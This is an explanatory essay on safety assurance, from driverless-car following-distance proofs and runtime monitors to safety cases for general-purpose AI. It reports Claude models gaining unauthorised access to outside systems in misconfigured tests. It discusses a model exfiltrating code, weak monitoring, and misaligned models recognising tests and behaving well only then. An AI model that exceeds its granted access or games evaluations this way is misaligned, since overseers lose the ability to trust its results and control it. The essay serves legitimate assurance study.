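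Only tests can provide evidence that it is right, and they are as impractical here as for other software when the target is one failure in a billion. Images make testing harder still, because successive frames from one landing are far from independent, and a collection with no flooded runways would not represent the conditions at Warsaw.

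## Driverless cars and robots

Driverless cars also depend on neural networks to interpret images, and nobody can prove that those interpretations are correct. Engineers can reduce the problem by limiting what the car does with the networks' output. They might make the car obey a formal rule, such as a minimum following distance, or add a runtime monitor that takes over when the car is about to get into danger. Either way, the proof concerns a component much simpler than the network.

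### A rule for following distance

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

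No rule can keep a car out of every accident, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another car from swerving into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. It mathematically defines five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

For following distance, RSS assumes the worst reasonable case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind is still accelerating. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed, ρ the rear car's response time and *a* its greatest acceleration. Let *b* be the least braking the rear car can guarantee, and *B* the most the front car will apply. Then:

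1. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v* + *a*ρ.
2. It needs another (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* to stop.
3. The front car stops after *u*²/2*B*.
4. The rear car must end up behind the front car, so the gap at the start must be at least

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the response time is half a second. The rear car can accelerate at up to 0.3*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and can brake at 0.6*g* or more. The front car brakes at 0.7*g* at most. The rear car travels 12.9 metres before it brakes and 59.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 45.5 metres. The safe gap is therefore 26.9 metres.

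### What the proof covers

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car may then accelerate for at most the response time before it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes dangerous, the required response leads to a safe gap or a standstill without a collision, and the same argument then applies again.

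A car that obeys the rule will therefore never hit the car in front, if the front car never brakes harder than *B* and never rolls backwards. The proof does not depend on how the car chooses its route or speed, so a neural network can make those choices as long as the final command obeys the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

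Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes than the front car. It compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. If the front car in the example could brake at only 0.3*g*, the formula would give a safe gap of zero, but the rear car would gain 2.2 metres before the speeds matched and would need at least that much room. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a second formula for the cases the first one misses.

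*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the RSS rules as theorems about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, the approach Jeannin's team took for aircraft. It treats cars travelling in the same direction separately from cars approaching each other in one lane. Approaching cars share the responsibility for braking, so the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. With the figures above and both cars braking at 0.6*g*, that gap would be 145 metres.

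### Ice, brakes and other drivers

Koopman and colleagues accept most of the mathematics but doubt that a car can determine the values to put into it. They are not hostile critics, since Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the research, and one of the colleagues, Weast, worked at Intel.

A car cannot measure how hard the car in front can brake. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1*g*, but new tyres or brakes can change a particular car's limit. If the front car in the example braked at 1*g* instead of 0.7*g*, the rear car would hit it at about 46 km/h, even though it had obeyed the rule. A very cautious designer could treat every car ahead as stationary, but this would increase the gap to 72 metres and disrupt normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

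The car's own braking also varies with brake wear, overheating, wet roads and slopes. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car going down a 10% slope cannot slow down, because gravity pulls it forward as strongly as the tyres can hold it back. Two cars on the same road may have very different grip. The front car might brake on a track that other tyres have cleared of snow, while the car behind is slightly to one side, on ice. If the rear car could brake at only 0.05*g* and the front car at 0.7*g*, the safe gap would be 682 metres.

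Perception can also fail, because any run of sensor readings has a small probability of being badly wrong. Koopman and colleagues doubt that a car, which has to react quickly, could collect enough readings to reduce that probability to one in a billion per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should detect every object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. But heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser sensors together, so their proposal has the same weakness as a fault tree that assumes independent failures.

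Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry, level road or icy hills, and proving a safe distance for each. The car must then select the set that applies. It might switch to the icy set before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has not detected ice. This gives engineers a specific assumption to test, but the proof does not hold if the car selects the wrong set. A car that treats an icy road as dry could leave a gap of 27 metres when it needs hundreds.

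### The Simplex design

A car also needs something to enforce the rule. A common design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which can be a neural network and normally drives the machine
- a simple safety controller that engineers can verify
- a runtime monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

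The monitor cannot wait until the machine is in an unsafe state, because by then it may be too late to recover. Engineers first work out a recovery set *R*, which contains only states from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At each check, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if this condition holds for the current state *x*:

for every command *c* and disturbance *w*, next(*x*, *c*, *w*) ∈ *R*

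This means the machine will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the complex controller does and whatever the surroundings do within the assumed limits. A machine that starts in *R* therefore stays there under either controller, and the proof does not depend on the network's internal workings.

RSS fits this design well. The safety controller brakes at *b* or harder, and the recovery set contains the states in which the gap is at least *d*. Suppose the car in the example is 30 metres behind the car in front. The required gap is 26.9 metres, so the network stays in control. If the front car slows to 24 metres per second, the required gap rises to 30.5 metres and the monitor applies the brakes. The response time in the formula must include the delay between checks.

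### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

Engineers can allow for sensor errors if they know how large the errors can be. Suppose the monitor may overestimate the gap by up to 2 metres and the front car's speed by up to 1 metre per second. When it measures the front car's speed as 25 metres per second, it should use 24 in its calculation and require a measured gap of 32.5 metres instead of 26.9.

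A missed object is much harder to allow for. If the monitor gets its list of objects from the same network as the complex controller, both will miss the object and the monitor will not intervene. Giving the monitor its own sensor and a simpler way of detecting objects helps, as long as its detection does not fail at the same time as the network's. False detections are also dangerous, because they could make the monitor brake hard in fast traffic. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a literature survey, cites Perception Simplex, a design that aims for verifiable collision avoidance despite faults in obstacle detection.

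Another option is to monitor the network's operating conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) describe this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*. They used hazard analysis and a fault tree to identify conditions that could make the car miss a pedestrian, such as fog, poor light and speed. In operation, the monitor combines measurements of these conditions with information about the network and its data to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly.

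They also had a program learn the limits of safe operation from simulations, and the results show why people need to review such limits. One published example looks backwards, because a car going faster than about 57 km/h in heavy rain is within its limits when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres but outside them when visibility is better.

### Standards for automated vehicles

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with hardware failures and software bugs. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car without any faults can still make a dangerous decision. Three newer standards address this problem:

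- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has failed. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are safe or unsafe and known or unknown. They then try to make the known unsafe ones safe and to discover the unknown ones.
- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including the data developers use to train and test them.
- UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many topics that the safety case has to address, and developers must keep checking the argument against experience on the road.

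Developers following ISO 21448 would investigate whether the car recognises ice on the road and how it behaves when it fails to. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they would also ask whether the training data include enough icy roads. A safety case under UL 4600 could use the RSS proof as evidence about following distance, but it would need separate evidence that the car's assumptions about braking hold in winter. These standards make someone responsible for looking for the missing friction measurement, although none of them supplies it.

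Newer driving systems that accept spoken or written instructions bring further hazards, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse towards a pedestrian. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the hazards of SimLingo, a system of this kind that drives in a simulator. The paper's safety case has to show that SimLingo both rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would be useless. The paper considers nine situations, which include intersections, overtaking and reversing but not closed roads.

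### Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove on sections closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in which cars drove past closure signs on ramps. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

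On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It also paused freeway driving in other states.

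Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers, according to the headline of Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Even if this is true, it does not answer the DMV, because crash figures count only harm that has already happened. The DMV acted on a hazard to road workers, who do not expect traffic inside a closure.

The RSS rule for following distance would not have kept the cars out, because a closed lane is often empty and an empty lane satisfies the rule. The rules about pedestrians would protect workers the car detects, but would not forbid the car to enter the lane. Someone would have to add a rule such as "never enter a closed lane" and define "closed" by things a car can sense, such as cones, signs and barriers. The proof would then depend on the assumption that the car senses every closure, much as the A320's interlock depended on *sensed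 ground*.

A runtime monitor would need its own way of detecting closures. It would also have to act before the car passed the cones, while there was still room to change lanes. The usual fallback is to stop, but stopping inside the closure could leave the car in the path of construction machinery. The authorities could independently tell the monitor about closures. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, driverless cars must leave or stay out of areas marked off during a public safety incident. A monitor could easily enforce such a boundary, but only for closures that someone had reported accurately and in time.

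By the summer, hazard analysts could easily foresee problems at construction closures, because 13 incidents had already made them a known unsafe scenario. In the terms of ISO 21448, Waymo needed evidence that its repair would also work at closures unlike the first 13. The November incidents suggest that the evidence was not good enough. The incident on Highway 280 was harder to foresee. A car can pass a patrol car at a safe distance and still undermine the officers' effort to slow traffic, so the analysts would have needed to know how the highway patrol does this.

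The ban resembles a proposal in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) that regulators approve particular uses in particular contexts and revise the list as evidence comes in, somewhat as drug regulators do. California withdrew approval for one context, freeways, without taking the cars off every road. The paper also recommends that developers seek out difficult contexts under close supervision before normal service begins. For Waymo, that could mean staging many different closures, with misplaced cones, missing signs and officers directing traffic by hand, before carrying passengers on freeways again.

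### Formal evidence in robot safety cases

If regulators keep revising what they approve, developers have to keep their safety cases up to date, and two robotics projects have tried to automate part of this work. Both use RoboChart, a language for modelling robot control software as states and transitions. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

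1. An engineer rewrites a requirement in restricted English, using a template.
2. Software turns it into a formal statement.
3. A model checker or theorem prover checks the statement against the RoboChart model.
4. Software inserts the result into the safety case as evidence.

If the design changes, the last three steps can run again without an engineer. Yan and colleagues applied the process to a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire. These systems are different enough to be good evidence that the process is not tied to one kind of robot. But the proofs are about models of the software, and people still have to write the upper part of the safety case.

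In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) set out a broader plan that covers design, operation and later changes. So far they have carried out only the design stage, on models of an imagined robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A "safety wrapper" sits between the robot's navigator and its motors, like the monitor in Simplex. The wrapper slows the robot when radiation exceeds one threshold. Above a higher threshold, it stops the robot, which then waits to be retrieved. In both cases the wrapper ignores the operator's commands.

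A model checker explored the wrapper's 209 states and confirmed that it can never get stuck and always responds predictably. Abeywickrama and colleagues then used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to study whole missions. They assumed a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, which comes to about 4% over four moves. Their software reruns PRISM and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case whenever an engineer saves a changed property.

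One of the published properties is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always makes the robot slow down, but the printed formula does not match that description. It requires every mission to reach a state with warning-level radiation and the robot in its slow mode, so a mission that never meets such radiation would violate it. Correcting the formula would expose another problem, because in the published model the robot can move on before the wrapper reacts to a reading. An automatic link between the model checker and the safety case would not catch a mismatch between a formula and its description, so the human check that DO-333 requires for formal statements would be useful here too.

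The fallback also needs a hazard analysis. The paper at one point describes the response to critical radiation as immediate withdrawal, but in the model the robot stops where it is. If people then have to fetch it, they may need to enter the most radioactive part of the building.

Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to add learned components later, along with monitors that check the design's assumptions during operation. A monitor that detected a violation would reopen the safety-case claim that relied on the assumption. With driverless taxis, for example, the first time a car drove into a construction closure, a monitor would reopen the claim that the fleet recognises such closures.

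## General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude has no fixed use, unlike a driverless taxi, whose engineers can at least list the situations it should handle. The same model may write software, advise a patient and run experiments for the company that trained it, and its developers discover much of what it can do only after training. The people trying to assure these models have nevertheless split between formal verification and safety engineering. Some want a mathematical guarantee about a model's effects on the world, while others analyse the company and the safeguards around the model and present their findings as a safety case.

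### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematical approach, which has three parts. To illustrate them, suppose an AI system decides each hour how much water to pump into a town's tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, and the pump can deliver up to 50 cubic metres an hour.

| Part | Its job | For the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect the world | The level rises by the inflow and falls by the town's demand, which is between 0 and 30 cubic metres an hour |
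| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The level always stays between 20 and 100 cubic metres |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right | Accepts or rejects each inflow the AI proposes |

If the level is *L* and the AI proposes an inflow *f*, the level an hour later will be between *L* + *f* − 30 and *L* + *f*. The verifier therefore accepts *f* only if:

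50 − *L* ≤ *f* ≤ 100 − *L*

At a level of 60, an inflow of 35 passes and an inflow of 50 fails. At every level from 20 to 100, the pump can deliver at least one inflow that passes, so by induction the tank never overflows or runs low. As with the Simplex design for cars, the proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses the inflow.

In the scheme of W, S and R, the world model is W, the safety specification is R, and the rule for accepting an inflow is S. The guarantee is therefore about outcomes, whereas most of the properties researchers proved about the ACAS Xu networks only related inputs to outputs. When a full proof is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. They do not count ordinary testing as a guarantee, because testers can miss serious failures. They use "safety" for the most important requirements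 on an AI system, not in the logician's sense.

### Dependence on the world model

Suppose a water main bursts and demand rises to 60 cubic metres an hour. If the tank's level is 20 and the verifier has accepted an inflow of 30, the tank will be empty within the hour. The proof is still valid, as it would have been at Warsaw, but the world model was wrong about demand.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including this kind of doubt in the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with a probability of at least:

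(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε for the tank is 1 in 10,000 per hour, the guarantee is about 90% for 1,000 hours but only 42% for a year. The tank might survive some surprises, so the real figure could be higher. But someone has to justify the value of ε, and the evidence would have to come from the kind of testing and field data that the approach was meant to improve on. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor to watch for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over.

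Under their even more demanding definition, the world model should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. No hazard analysis can demonstrate such completeness.

### Modelling people and defining harm

One objection is that nobody has an adequate model of people and society. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to understand. They propose describing a set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of them people do. The tank example does this by giving a range for demand without predicting when anyone will shower.

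That works for water because the pipes limit how much people can take. Nothing comparable limits how people might react to medical advice or a political argument. An assumption that reactions will fall within a narrow range would probably be false, but one broad enough to be true would include someone misusing almost any answer, so the verifier could approve very little.

The proponents also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so by then good world models must be possible. This is not very convincing, because a dangerous plan has to work only once, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do, including accidents that involve no plan. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The loss of the first Ariane 5 suggests that this is a real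 advantage.

A second objection is that "harm" has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people disagree about borderline cases. If engineers used something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints about a chatbot's advice, a system that tries to minimise complaints might learn to discourage people from complaining. The proponents reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help to draft and criticise specifications. But the SWE-Proof experiment showed that AI-written specifications are often incomplete even for ordinary code.

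Their best reply is to begin with narrow uses that engineers can model well. Examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such devices would be valuable even if the larger programme failed. The synthesiser's guarantee would still depend on someone having listed the right pathogens, and it would not cover a general-purpose model that someone might use to design the DNA.

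### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director. Its original aims were to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs, much as the verifier checks the inflows to the tank. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on these mathematical guarantees.

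The programme has changed a great deal since then. Dalrymple cancelled plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to software tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but rapid progress disproved this. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper who has since become director, adds in her revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

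ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. There is some precedent for this. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

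So far the programme has produced more plans and partial models than finished guarantees. ARIA is still building and testing the tools, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. One earlier team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

The new direction follows the advice to begin with narrow uses, but it also changes what the proofs are about. ARIA first wanted guarantees about what an AI system does in the world, whereas most of its new money is for proofs about software and hardware. Engineers understand a program's environment much better than they understand society, and AI can now write many of the proofs. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

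### STPA applied to an AI company

Safety engineers would start with the organisation that trains and uses the model. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to an imagined company to see what such a method would add.

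The company uses a model it does not fully trust to run research experiments on confidential code, and the hazard is that the model sends some of this code outside the company. Mylius drew a control structure that included the model, its users, a human auditor, monitoring programs and the team responsible for the safeguards, then considered how each command could be unsafe. Two of his findings show the range of causes, and the last column gives requirements that would follow from these findings.

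| Command | Unsafe when | Causes | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards team shuts the system down | It comes too late | Commercial pressure to finish the research, and security staff who lack the authority to insist | Security staff can stop the system without the research managers' agreement |
| The software clears the model's memory between tasks | It has no effect | A bug, and no check that the reset worked | The system confirms each reset before starting the next task |

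Formally verifying the reset function might have exposed the bug, but no proof about software would have revealed that the people responsible for a shutdown could be overruled. In that scenario, the software does what its designers intended.

Mylius's analysis demonstrates STPA but doesn't show that it makes AI companies safer. He analysed one of 18 hazards and worked through four unsafe commands. He compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case for the same scenario, but the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. He also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Tetteh and Fleming did analyse a real system, but the tool they studied is much simpler than an AI company.

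Mylius answers the common objection that STPA costs too much by citing a trial at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to examine the reliability of Google's services. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He recommends that an AI company have one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, then compare their findings with those of its existing methods. Such a trial would provide much better evidence than his example of an imagined company.

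### Test environments connected to the internet

Real incidents suggest that STPA's questions are useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the open internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner.

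The test relied on a false environment assumption, namely that its environment was isolated. An analyst using STPA would ask when the command "start the test" is dangerous. One answer is "when the environment can reach the internet", so the requirement is to check the connection before every run. This is easy to see in hindsight, but Mylius had already identified a similar gap on paper, a memory reset that nobody checked.

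The feedback was unreliable too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It found the fourth incident in that set, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Safety cases for AI models

A hazard analysis can supply the claims in a safety case, but the evidence is harder to obtain for a general-purpose model than for an aircraft. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why conventional safety cases do not transfer easily. Developers cannot trace a model's behaviour to a design. There may be no correct answer to test against, so developers often argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier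 may also change the model after the assessment.

Some AI safety cases therefore rely on inability, the claim that a model could not cause a certain kind of harm even if it tried. With this argument, developers don't have to show that the model is well behaved. But they keep making models more capable, so they have to make the argument again for each new one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this general form about misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low. In simplified form, its eight claims are:

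1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low, even if Anthropic has missed it.
5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4.
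6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered the possible routes to harm well enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Claim 7 has the weakness that Graydon found in most safety arguments, since even an adequate search can miss something. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Each line makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic argues that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the lines are independent, but less so if one mistake could affect several of them.

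Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks and had gone unnoticed. Aviation engineers would call this a hidden failure and ask how often someone tests the safeguard.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They relied mainly on the first of the eight claims, that the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

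They nevertheless called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A low rating is weak evidence of low risk, even if it is correct, when the same method might also give a dangerous model a low rating.

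Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and none of the conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. That makes the criticism more credible, but Anthropic still had a veto that aircraft manufacturers don't have over their regulators' findings.

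METR had more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Readers who see only the agreement about overall risk can therefore miss the disagreement about how much margin remains.

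### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a landing-gear strut, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because a test can contain clues that it is a test. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is well behaved if a misaligned model can recognise the test. Suppose a well-behaved model passes 99% of the time, and a misaligned model that cannot recognise tests passes 10% of the time. A pass is then about ten times as likely from the well-behaved model, which makes it useful evidence. If the misaligned model instead recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, it passes 91% of the time. A pass is then only about 1.1 times as likely from the well-behaved model, so the test provides almost no evidence.

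More tests may not help, because the model might recognise them all by the same clues, much as a shared cause disables both strut sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues use this problem to argue for guarantees based on a world model, pointing out that any test result depends on the test being similar enough to real use. Evidence from real use would help fill the gap, so METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are especially important.

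### What certification would require

A regulator certifies an aircraft for particular uses, in a fixed configuration and against a stated standard. Neither formal verification nor safety engineering can yet provide all three for a general-purpose model.

| Requirement | Guaranteed safe AI | Hazard analysis and safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A use narrow enough to model | A list of permitted uses and users |
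| Evidence about the surroundings | Tests and field data that support the world model | A hazard analysis of the real company and product, with checks that the safeguards work |
| Evidence about the AI | A proof that covers the exact system in service | Tests that remain informative if the model recognises them, and reliable monitoring |
| Acceptable risk | A numerical limit that the public has helped to choose | An agreed meaning for words such as "low" |
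| Independent assessment | People who can judge the world model and the specification | Access to internal evidence and freedom to publish |
| Changes to the model | A new proof, unless the verifier checks every output | A review of every claim that depended on the old model |

Only the safety case already gives an assessor something to examine for today's general-purpose models, but METR's review shows that the evidence is still too weak to support much confidence. Guaranteed safe AI is closer to certification where the use is narrow. A regulator could certify the water tank's controller without certifying the general-purpose model inside it, because the verifier checks every inflow the model proposes. The regulator would still need evidence about the town's demand for water and what happens when a main bursts.
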